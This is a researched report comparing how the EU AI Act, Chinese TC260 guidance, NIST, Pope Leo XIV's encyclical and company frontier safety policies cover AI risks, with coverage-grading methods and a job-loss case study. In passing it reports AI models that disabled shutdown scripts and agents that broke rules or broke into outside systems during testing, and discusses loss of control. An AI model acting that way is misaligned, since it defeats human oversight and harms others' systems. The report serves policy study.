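# Which risks AI frameworks leave out: the EU AI Act, Chinese standards, NIST, religious documents and company safety policies

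## What are the five kinds of document, and when does one leave a risk out?

An AI risk framework is a document in which an institution sets out what could go wrong with artificial intelligence and, usually, what people should do about it. These documents differ widely in standing. The European Union's AI Act is a law. China's standards bodies issue technical standards and guidance, and the US standards institute NIST publishes voluntary advice. Churches have issued moral teaching on AI. AI companies publish frontier safety policies, which are their own rules for testing and restraining their most capable models. The documents' lists of risks overlap, but no two are the same.

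These documents differ widely in how they treat job loss. Pope Leo XIV gives work a long passage in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter from a pope) on AI. The 2025 edition of China's main AI safety framework covers the risk more briefly, warning of "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor" (quoted in Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*). Frontier safety policies barely mention it. On 29 September 2026, six technology companies signed a joint commitment at the White House that provides for internal controls, internal oversight, outside audits and supervision by company boards. Wang and Wu (2026), in *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均*, an opinion article on sharing AI's gains and risks, point out that the commitment mainly concerns dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and leaves out employment and the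 distribution of income.

Whether an omission is careless depends largely on what the document is for, whom it binds, and what else the same institution has published. Omissions alone are not enough to conclude that the companies were less thorough than the pope.

### The five kinds of document

The EU AI Act is the only statute among the five. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) lists the parties it covers: providers, who develop AI and put it out under their own brand; deployers, who use it in their work; and distributors, who supply it to the EU market without having developed or imported it. A company based elsewhere must comply if it wants to sell in the EU. The maximum fine for the most serious breach, engaging in a practice the Act prohibits, is €35 million or 7% of a company's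 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice that helps them meet their mandatory duties under the Act.

Chinese national standards are either mandatory or recommended. It is illegal to sell a product or service that fails a mandatory standard, while a recommended standard is binding only where a regulation or contract refers to it. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issue both kinds. CSET's *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of a draft standard on training data, lists both bodies as authors. TC260, a technical committee on cybersecurity, does much of the drafting.

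TC260's best-known AI document, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is guidance rather than a standard. It is written for developers of models and algorithms, service providers and users. The committee released it on 14 September 2026, replacing the 2025 edition, and drafted it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a benchmark that regulators may follow, though not mandatory. Even so, a risk that TC260 only describes one year can become the subject of a binding rule a year or two later. Four months after the first edition of 2024, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025, Sheehan and Singer report,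 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, had taken effect. In July 2026 the authorities approved the drafting of a mandatory standard on the basic safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a newsletter from a national engineering centre, 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is part of the US Department of Commerce and cannot regulate AI companies. It published its AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 in January 2023 and a companion document on generative AI in July 2024. Both are for any organisation that designs, builds, deploys or uses AI. Following them is voluntary unless a statute or contract makes it a condition of something else. Sheehan and Singer class both NIST's framework and the Chinese one as nonregulatory guidance that could inform later rules, but they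 expect China to turn its framework into rules much faster.

The chief religious document is *Magnifica Humanitas*, which Leo XIV signed on 15 May 2026, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The Vatican released the text ten days later. It had already addressed AI in *Antiqua et Nova*, a 2025 note from two of its departments, but an encyclical ranks higher. The commentary *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* describes this as a leap to a text with the full weight of Catholic social teaching. Catholics owe such teaching serious assent. Companies and governments can disregard it without penalty, though they may have to answer to voters, employees and investors who have read it.

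Frontier safety policies come from the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company revises its own policy when it chooses, so there is no single current version. Typically, the company tests a model for dangerous abilities and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must add stronger safeguards. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a sample policy for an imaginary developer that wants to address "potential catastrophic risks". Under the central rule in an earlier copy from METR, the developer goes ahead with development or deployment only if it judges the risk acceptable.

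These policies began as voluntary promises that a company could rewrite at will, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large frontier developers to publish such a policy and follow it or face civil penalties. METR's sample also shows the EU's influence, because METR drew it primarily from the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. A company policy and a European code may therefore list the same risk because one borrowed it from the other, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of agreement than if the two had been written independently.

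### How the same danger gets different names

In safety engineering, a hazard is something that could cause damage, and a harm is the damage itself. A risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the AI Act defines risk similarly. A risk category is a heading for a group of concerns, and these headings can differ considerably between frameworks.

TC260's Framework 3.0 describes reports of models that were told to shut down and instead disabled the shutdown script. A model with that tendency is a hazard, and the harm would be any damage that followed because nobody could stop it in time. The framework divides this danger among three categories, so a reader who checked only one would miss most of it. Disabling a shutdown script comes under the safety of the model itself. Agents that break rules and launch cyberattacks while pursuing a legitimate task come under risks of application.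 The possibility of AI escaping human control altogether comes under risks from AI's effects on society.

CBRN and loss of control are two categories that recur across the frameworks. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fear is that a model will supply knowledge that once required years of training. A passage of China's 2025 framework, quoted in English by China Daily, describes extremists or terrorists using AI to gain know-how and even to design, make and use such weapons. Chinese drafters wrote of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, which is close to CBRN but not identical. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, gives the worst case as human extinction, a possibility that researchers at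 Anthropic have raised, and says Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks. Unlike CBRN, which identifies the means of harm, loss of control describes a condition and leaves open what harm would follow.

Some of the variation comes from what each document is meant to govern. The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and managing workers, so an employer who lets an AI system choose which staff to dismiss is using a high-risk system. Dismissing a whole department because an AI system can now do its work does not, on that ground, make the system high-risk. Frontier safety policies are based on what a model can do, before anyone has put it to a particular use. Several companies have set a threshold at roughly the point where a model could do the work of an AI researcher. Their concern is that AI development would speed up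 beyond anyone's ability to manage it, not that the researcher would lose a job. Catholic teaching starts from the human person and regards work as part of a person's dignity, so it treats the loss of the job as the harm, regardless of what the software did or how safely it did it.

The division is not absolute, because the AI Act also contains rules about capabilities, built on the idea of systemic risk. Kyrychenko and colleagues summarise the Act's definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and that can spread at scale. On some readings, this definition is wide enough to include mass unemployment, although it doesn't mention unemployment by name.

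Headings also affect which risks drafters notice. The 2024 edition of the Chinese framework had two classes of risk, those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its application. Job loss doesn't fit easily into either, and the edition contained only one vague remark about changing views of employment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* recounts that the 2025 edition added a class of derivative risks and included job replacement in it.

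### Degrees of coverage and reasons for absence

A coverage grade measures how fully a framework deals with a risk. It has four levels, which are enough to distinguish a passing mention from a rule that carries a penalty. Researchers have published more detailed scoring exercises.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Silent | Employment, in the six companies' joint commitment as Wang and Wu describe it |
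| 1 | Named only | AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee, in the preface to Framework 3.0 taken alone |
| 2 | Given specific provisions | Weapons knowledge, in the 2025 Chinese framework's advice to keep sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of training |
| 3 | Given provisions that someone can enforce | Emotion recognition in the workplace, which the AI Act bans with narrow exceptions and on pain of fines |

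Choosing between 1 and 2 takes some judgement. The 2025 Chinese framework's countermeasure for the spread of flaws from open-source models is that assessment of the problem "should be strengthened", which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. A provision that gives nobody anything definite to do is better graded 1.

NIST and the pope cannot reach grade 3 by their own authority, however much they write about a risk. A high grade therefore reflects legal power as well as attention, and the encyclical's lack of 3s doesn't necessarily mean a lack of concern. The grades also describe provisions on paper, so they don't show whether an authority enforces a rule or how closely a company follows voluntary guidance.

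A framework can score 0 for three reasons. The first is a scope exclusion, a clause that expressly places a use, an actor or a stage of development outside the framework. The AI Act, for example, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so its omission of weapons is deliberate.

A delegated risk is one that a framework omits because another instrument of the same institution deals with it. The EU already had a general law on personal data, the GDPR, before it passed the AI Act, and Kyrychenko and colleagues treat these two laws and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, as parts of one body of regulation. Someone who read only the AI Act could easily underestimate how much protection Europeans have against misuse of their data. But delegation can weaken a rule if the first instrument is binding and the second is voluntary, so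 it helps to check what the second one requires.

The remaining omissions are blind spots, risks that a framework leaves out even though its scope doesn't exclude them and no other instrument covers them. The risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were probably a blind spot for the Chinese government until 2025. Sheehan and Singer call that year's framework the government's first authoritative discussion of these risks, which implies that no earlier instrument had covered them, although Chinese developers were already releasing such models widely. The example also suggests that blind spots can be temporary. Calling a risk a blind spot is always provisional, because institutions of this size publish a great deal and an instrument that covers the risk may have been missed.

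A document's purpose affects how much its omissions should count. In paragraph 97 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says he is not attempting a comprehensive treatment of AI, so it would be odd to fault him for leaving out a risk such as corrupted training data. The stated aim of METR's sample policy is to prevent catastrophe, so one would expect it to have no section on hiring bias. TC260 set out to classify the safety risks of AI in general, from chips to social structure, so an omission from its classification is harder to excuse.

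Still, institutions choose their purposes, and a narrow purpose can be convenient. Wang and Wu make roughly this complaint, and want AI governance to cover the protection of workers as well as technical safety. A company could answer that employment policy is the job of governments and doesn't belong in a test for deciding whether to release a model. That seems a reasonable answer for a frontier safety policy. It explains why the company leaves out the risk to workers, but it doesn't show that a government has addressed that risk.

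## How can documents this different be compared?

Researchers who compare AI governance documents usually work in five steps. They choose a common list of risks, extract the passages related to risk, match each passage to a risk on the list, grade how fully the document deals with that risk, and check whether a second coder gets the same result. A coder is the person or language model that does the matching and grading. Researchers have to make choices at every step, and some of those choices change the results.

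### From a passage to a grade

The documents have no list of risks in common, so researchers have to supply one. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) puts the number of AI risk taxonomies, or organised classifications, at 74 or more. For the MIT AI Risk Repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies and sorted them into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Several later projects use the resulting list. The fullest of the 65 taxonomies covered 19 of the 24 subdomains, and the average was 8. Almost any document will therefore look incomplete against a list this long, even one written to classify AI risks.

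Headings also rarely correspond. TC260 groups risks by where they come from, while most Western lists group them by the harm they do. Eticas, which audits AI systems, therefore records whether a match between two frameworks is exact, close or narrow, rather than only whether one exists. Leakage of personal information is an exact match for one of the MIT subdomains and a close match for NIST's heading on data privacy. It is only a narrow match for the AI Act, where the nearest provision concerns attacks on confidentiality.

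Extracting risks from documents requires rules about what counts as a mention. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, excludes phrases such as "privacy concerns" unless the company links them to AI. It also excludes shareholder proposals, because they don't express the company's own view.

Assigning a passage to the right risk is harder than noticing that it mentions one. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) tested a language model on 474 mentions of AI in company annual reports. It measured agreement by Jaccard similarity, the number of labels that both coders chose divided by the number that either chose. If one coder chooses "privacy" and "cyberattack" and the other chooses "privacy" and "discrimination", they share one label out of three and score 0.33. The model averaged 0.73 for the type of mention but 0.33 for the category of risk. It also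 tagged 40 passages as reports of actual harm, all of them wrongly.

For agreement between coders, researchers often use kappa, which discounts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each mark 90% of the cells in a table as silent. If they did so at random, they would still agree on 82% of the cells. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, so if they in fact agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.08 divided by 0.18, or about 0.44. The correction matters because tables of AI risks are mostly zeros. In *Unmitigated?*, agreement between human coders ranged from 0.43 to 0.72. For grades that run from low to high, a weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 0 and 3 as worse than one between 0 and 1. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses weighted kappa for ratings of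 harm severity.

### Building the list from the documents

One way to compare these documents without imposing an outside list of risks is to build the list from the documents themselves. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) builds its list from a line-by-line reading of eight government policies and 16 company policies. The government texts were the EU's AI Act and GDPR, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The company texts came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Baidu. The researchers coded the texts by hand, without language models, to avoid invented content.

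The result has four levels, with 4 categories at the top, 16 at the second level, 45 at the third and 314 at the bottom. For example, "System & Operational Risks" contains "Operational Misuses", which contains "advice in heavily regulated industries". That category is divided into particular kinds of advice. One of these is accounting, which only Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned.

The team compared governments at the third level, where it found 23 categories in the EU texts, 23 in the Chinese texts and 20 in the American order. The paper gives the number common to all three as seven, but then lists ten:

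- automated decision-making
- unsafe autonomous operation
- advice in regulated industries
- unfair market practices
- misrepresentation
- violations of specific rights
- privacy violations
- misuse of sensitive data
- discrimination
- other unlawful activity

Other categories appeared in only one jurisdiction. Only the Chinese texts covered disruption of the social order, and only the EU texts covered the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age, disability or poverty. The American order was the only government text with a category for displacing or disempowering workers.

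No company policy had that category either. Every company prohibited privacy violations, harassment and criminal use, but their other prohibitions partly followed the law where they operated. Only DeepSeek and Baidu prohibited disruption of the social order, and their policies covered more than 90% of the risks in China's rules for generative AI services. This overlap is probably due more to compliance than to independent judgement.

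Of the 314 categories, 72 come from pairing each kind of privacy violation with each kind of sensitive data, and another 60 from pairing discriminatory acts with protected characteristics such as race or age. These two groups make up over 40% of the list, so ranking documents by the number of categories they cover would heavily favor those that spell out characteristics one by one.

A bigger problem for this report is that AIR 2024 covers companies' acceptable use policies, which tell customers what they may not do with a model, but leaves out their frontier safety policies. The team made this choice because it wanted prohibitions that it could compare with law. The paper therefore provides little information about how companies deal with dangers from the model itself, such as loss of control.

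One of its main findings is also out of date, because President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025. That order was the only government text in the sample with a category for harm to workers.

### A thousand documents and one language model

Reading by hand limits a project to a few dozen texts. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, October 2025) reported a pilot that used a language model to classify more than 950. MIT researchers worked on the project with CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that maintains AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards. CSET's 2026 publication of the same title announced an April update covering more than 1,000 documents.

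The model grades each document's coverage of each of the 24 MIT subdomains as "none", "minimal" or "good". "None" means the document doesn't mention the risk, "minimal" means it mentions the risk briefly without specific measures, and "good" means it describes measures with clear procedures, typically for a paragraph or more. Before the pilot, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers and selected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison used six documents, a small test for an archive of this size, and CSET's account of it doesn't give figures for how often the model and reviewers agreed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way and that it uses spot-checks in the meantime.

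The 2026 results, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports them, fall into a clear pattern:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks on AI systems | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
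| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The high rank of governance failure is doubtful. This subdomain covers oversight that doesn't work or can't keep up, but almost every governance document describes some kind of oversight, and the model tended to count that as coverage. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers not to rely on the ranking for this reason. The scoring rules now require a document to describe how oversight might fail to count as coverage, but the team reports that the model still overstates coverage in documents that use governance language.

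The other column is more trustworthy because a model that reports coverage where there is none will tend to overstate weak coverage. A risk that still scores low is probably rare in the archive.

Other research suggests how large machine errors can be. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute had five models compare policy documents on 15 kinds of safety activity and score their similarity from 0 to 5. Three human experts scored two of the document pairs. The experts' scores were close to one another, but the models' scores differed from them by 1 to 2 points on average. Scores also varied substantially between models, and the researchers recommend combining several. Their task and models were different from those at MIT, so the errors there may be larger or smaller, but the result is a reason to distrust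 fine distinctions made by one model.

It is safer to have a person make the final decision on what the model proposes. For *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a researcher checked every field a model had proposed against the original text, and a second had to validate the doubtful ones. This checking takes far longer, which is presumably why nobody has done it for a thousand documents.

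Even if every document were coded perfectly, the comparison would still be limited by what the AGORA archive contains. Most of its documents are American, and most of those are federal. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) drew 684 federal texts from it. Many are bills that never became law. Of the documents that the project classes as binding law, 44% are enacted, 43% defunct and 12% proposed, according to learnbydoingwithsteven's summary of the update in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. AGORA also generally excludes laws that apply to AI but aren't specifically about it, so a risk that a government leaves to an older law can look neglected. The archive collects the work of lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies, so it doesn't cover encyclicals.

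The mapping is good evidence that American legislators have written much more about security than about the distribution of power or income, but it's weaker evidence about the rest of the world.

### Twenty-one instruments and one grader

The closest precedent for comparing whole frameworks is a forum post, *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), which scored 21 prominent instruments on 29 risks. The instruments included the AI Act, NIST's framework and three companies' frontier safety policies. The post's 0-to-3 scale is essentially the same as the one used for coverage grades here.

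The mean of the resulting 609 scores was 0.64. Franklin also grouped the 29 risks into eight domains, which gives 168 combinations of instrument and domain. Of these, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Almost all the scores of 3 came from the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Alignment and control had the highest average, at 1.04, and economic and systemic risks had the lowest, at 0.30.

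The companies' policies scored higher than the AI Act on the dangers of advanced models. On alignment and control, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies each scored 2.3 and the AI Act scored 1.3. On security and conflict, those two policies each scored 2.3, OpenAI's scored 2.0 and the AI Act scored 0.5. But on economic and systemic risks, Anthropic's scored 0.3 and Google DeepMind's 0.0, and both scored 0.3 on human and societal risks. Franklin concludes that the companies' policies are strong where safety overlaps with their commercial interests and weak where the companies may contribute to the risks.

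Franklin made all these judgements alone, so agreement between coders can't be measured. The post links to the scores, the excerpts behind them and the reasons, so anyone can dispute a particular score. Small differences shouldn't carry much weight, because each of the eight domains contains only three or four of the 29 risks, and raising one risk by one grade moves the domain score by about 0.3. A single sentence could explain the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind on economic risks, but not the larger gap between Anthropic and the AI Act on security and conflict.

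The overall mean is harder to interpret. It counts the step from silence to a mention as equal to the step from provisions to enforcement, though the second may matter far more to someone at risk. It also lowers the score of any instrument with a narrow purpose. A policy with good provisions on a quarter of the 29 risks and silence on the rest would average 0.5, below the mean, even if it did everything it was meant to do. A zero can mean either that a risk was overlooked or that it was deliberately left out of scope. The AI Act scores 0.5 on security and conflict partly because the EU excluded military and national security uses from the Act.

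Franklin gives no company policy a 3 on any risk, on the ground that nothing enforces voluntary promises. But under SB 53, California can now penalise a large developer that departs from its published policy. It would be reasonable either to credit that power to the statute and leave the policy at 2, or to raise the policy to 3 wherever the statute applies. The scores also date from April 2026, and companies often revise these policies.

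### Grading job loss

Job loss, which here means people losing work because AI can do it instead, shows how much the comparison depends on rules that seem minor.

The AI Act gets 0 because its rules on managing staff don't address AI replacing workers. In a line-by-line reading, AIR 2024 found no provision on labour-force disruption in either the EU or the Chinese texts.

China still scores 1, because those texts didn't include TC260's framework. The framework's 2025 edition warns of falling demand for traditional labour, and a warning alone scores at most 1.

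NIST also scores 1. Its 2024 companion on generative AI briefly mentions labour markets as an example of effects that extend beyond any single system, but none of its twelve risk categories is about employment.

The encyclical is the difficult case because it contains moral guidance rather than clauses with legal effect. Leo XIV writes about work at length, but length doesn't determine the grade. A coder who expects something like a legal requirement would give its discussion of work a 1. A coder who accepts moral guidance as a provision, as long as it makes clear who should do what, could give it a 2. The second rule seems fairer, since the first would keep religious teaching at 1 on every subject, however specific it was.

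Frontier safety policies get 0. Franklin lists labour displacement among the risks that they ignore.

| Kind of document | Grade for job loss | Covered if naming the risk is enough? | Covered if provisions are necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 0 | No | No |
| Chinese standards and guidance | 1 | Yes | No |
| NIST | 1 | Yes | No |
| Religious documents | 1 or 2 | Yes | Perhaps |
| Frontier safety policies | 0 | No | No |

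If naming the risk counts as coverage, three of the five kinds of document cover job loss. If coverage requires provisions, at most one does, and if it requires enforcement, none does. Someone could accurately cite these grades to argue either that institutions widely recognise the problem or that almost none has acted on it. The definition of coverage also changes the result in larger samples. Of the 684 federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined, 36 mention inequality and declining job quality, but only 7 give the subject good coverage.

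The right threshold depends on the purpose. A grade of 1 shows that an institution has noticed a risk, which is enough when searching for blind spots, but it doesn't show that the institution has done anything to protect people.

The breadth of a category can matter even more than the threshold. The MIT subdomain on employment combines automated jobs, worse jobs and exploitative relations between workers and employers. Under a heading that broad, the AI Act's grade would rise from 0 to 3, because the Act has enforceable rules on how employers use AI to manage staff. AIR also had a broad heading, which included undue surveillance of workers, but didn't place the AI Act under it. Presumably it filed the Act's rules on managing workers under automated decision-making. Another team could have filed them differently and reported that Europe was ahead of the United States on protecting workers.

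The edition matters too: the vague remark on employment in the 2024 Chinese framework barely earns a 1.

### Eighteen risks

A common list of risks for these five kinds of document has to be short enough for a person to grade each document against it, and broad enough to include concerns that only one kind of institution is likely to raise. The MIT list is a good starting point, but it reflects the technical and academic literature its compilers used. It has no separate heading for dependence on foreign chips, or for the risk that AI leads people to think of themselves as machines. The list of eighteen risks below keeps most of the MIT list's content, splits some of its broader headings and adds several risks that it lacks.

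| Risk | Meaning | Nearest MIT subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | AI treats some groups worse or works less well for them | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance |
| Privacy | AI leaks, infers or misuses personal information | Compromise of privacy |
| False or harmful content | AI produces falsehoods, abuse or dangerous advice | False information; toxic content |
| Politically forbidden content | AI produces material that a state bans on political or social grounds | None of its own |
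| Manipulation and emotional dependence | AI exploits people's weaknesses, or they come to rely on it emotionally | Overreliance; targeted manipulation |
| Cyberattack | People or AI agents use AI to attack computer systems, or attackers target AI itself | Security vulnerabilities; cyberattacks and weapons |
| CBRN | AI helps someone to make or use weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks and weapons |
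| Loss of control | People can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system | AI pursuing its own goals |
| AI that automates AI research | AI speeds up its own development beyond people's ability to manage it | Part of dangerous capabilities |
| Job loss | People lose work because AI can do it | Part of inequality and employment quality |
| Concentration of power | A few companies, states or people gain excessive power through AI | Power centralisation |
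| Environmental cost | AI consumes energy, water and materials or causes pollution | Environmental harm |
| Exploited labour in the supply chain | People who label data, moderate content or mine minerals work in abusive conditions | None of its own |
| Foreign control of the supply chain | Another country can cut off chips, software or models | None |
| Military use | Armed forces use AI to select targets, attack or make decisions in war | Part of cyberattacks and weapons |
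| A degraded idea of the human person | People come to value one another by the standards of machines | None; partly loss of human agency |
| Harm to AI systems themselves | People mistreat AI systems that may have interests of their own | AI welfare and rights |
| Failures among interacting AI agents | Agents collude, conflict or spread errors to one another | Multi-agent risks |

The table omits seven of the 24 MIT subdomains. Pollution of the information ecosystem, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and the devaluation of human effort overlap with several rows, including false content, privacy and job loss. Competitive dynamics, governance failure and lack of transparency mostly make other harms more likely or harder to correct. Lack of capability or robustness is a more serious omission. Unreliable AI is the most common concern in the taxonomies that Slattery and colleagues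 collected, and NIST and the EU both give it a lot of attention, but that work counts here only where it reduces one of the eighteen harms.

The list also makes differences easier to find. It includes politically forbidden content because content security is an aim of Chinese regulation, and the degraded idea of the human person because of Catholic teaching. Only one kind of document is likely to cover each of these risks. A list drawn only from concerns that all five institutions share would make them look much more alike. The number of risks a framework misses is therefore less informative than which ones it misses and whether it had a reason to include them.

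Grading eighteen risks in five kinds of document produces ninety grades, and assigning them requires examining each kind closely. Where documents of one kind differ, as company policies do, the grade describes what most of them contain, and important exceptions need separate mention. One reader assigns all the grades, which is also the main weakness of Franklin's grades. A difference of one grade between two frameworks is therefore weak evidence that one takes a risk more seriously. If one framework omits a risk and another has detailed provisions on it, the grader's judgment is much less likely to explain the difference.

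## What does the EU AI Act leave out?

The AI Act has enforceable rules on most of the harms that a single AI product or model can cause, from biased hiring software to assistance with biological weapons. It has much less on harms that no single product causes, such as job loss and the concentration of power, and nothing on the working conditions of the people who label training data. It also excludes military use.

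This pattern comes partly from the reasons for passing the law. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha gives two in the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. The EU wanted to address dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights that existing laws didn't yet cover, and it feared that each member state would adopt its own AI rules. The first recital of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) puts the working of the internal market ahead of protection from harm. (Recitals explain an EU law's purpose at the start of the text and guide its interpretation, but impose no duties.) Most of the Act's duties therefore fall on companies that sell or use AI products, and these duties start when a product reaches the market.

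### How the Act finds risks

The Act has no single list of risks. It has four sets of rules, and each has its own trigger.

| Rules | Trigger | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | One of ten listed practices | February 2025 for eight, December 2026 for two |
| High-risk systems (Article 6, Annexes I and III) | A listed area of use, or a role in the safety of a regulated product | December 2027 for areas of use, August 2028 for products |
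| Transparency (Article 50) | AI that talks to people, generates content or reads emotions | August 2026 |
| Systemic risk (Articles 51 to 55) | A general-purpose model as capable as the most advanced ones | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

The dates for high-risk systems come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026.

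The original Article 5 banned eight practices:

- manipulating people in ways that are likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation
- scoring people on their behaviour or character and treating them badly as a result, where the treatment is disproportionate or unrelated to the behaviour
- predicting from a person's profile alone that he or she will commit a crime
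- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions

Six of the eight concern judging, sorting or identifying people. The drafters evidently had surveillance in mind more than accidents or weapons.

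Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Annex I adds AI that affects the safety of products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Providers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, examine training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. Outside biometrics, providers of stand-alone systems generally assess their own compliance.

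A system in one of the eight areas can be exempt from these duties if it doesn't materially influence a decision. The European Union's examples include software that sorts incoming documents into categories or improves the wording of a finished text. The provider decides whether the exemption applies, but must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so a tool that ranks job applicants on their personal characteristics doesn't qualify.

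Because the Act uses a fixed list of areas (Annex III), a harmful use outside them isn't classed as high-risk. Companion chatbots are probably the clearest example. None of the eight areas covers them, so their providers mainly have to tell users that they are talking to AI. The ban on manipulation applies only if the chatbot materially distorts someone's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that is labelled as AI may break no rule in the Act, even if a lonely person comes to depend on it. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation from Parliament, but only within the eight existing areas.

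The transparency rules cover deception. Besides identifying chatbots, companies must mark AI-generated content in a form machines can detect, label deepfakes, and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric data. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

The last set of rules applies to models rather than uses. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations of computation. CSET (2025) summarises Article 55 as requiring the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose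 models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A later argument about discrimination centred on that condition.

### What the Act puts outside its scope

Three exclusions in Article 2 matter most for this comparison. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that legislators left all three unchanged in July 2026.

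Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. Recital 24 gives two reasons: national security is the sole responsibility of member states, and public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells image-recognition software to both farmers and armies must comply with the Act, although the armies' use remains outside it. If an army adopts a civilian product, that use is outside too. If the police later take over a military system, the Act applies to them, because law enforcement isn't part of the exclusion. But according to an article on Verfassungsblog, national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. An agency that monitors a protest could plausibly describe its work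 as either, and has an incentive to call it national security, which is exempt from the Act.

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This would cover a model that a university builds and uses only to study proteins, but not a commercial chatbot that scientists also use for research.

Article 2(8) is broader. It excludes research, testing and development of any AI system or model "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", except for testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), has a similar exception for models used in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

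These clauses make sense for ordinary products, which can't hurt the public until someone sells them. They fit loss of control less well, because a capable agent could cause damage while its developer is still testing it. Lawyers disagree over whether the exclusion covers the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems during testing. A company might also use a powerful model internally and never sell it. The Act counts a company's own use as putting a system into service, but only if it happens in the EU, and most of the leading developers are American.

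Two smaller exclusions cover people who use AI for purely personal purposes and many systems released under free and open-source licences. The open-source exclusion doesn't cover systems that are high-risk, involve banned practices or fall under the transparency rules. Open models with systemic risk also remain subject to Article 55.

### The Code of Practice

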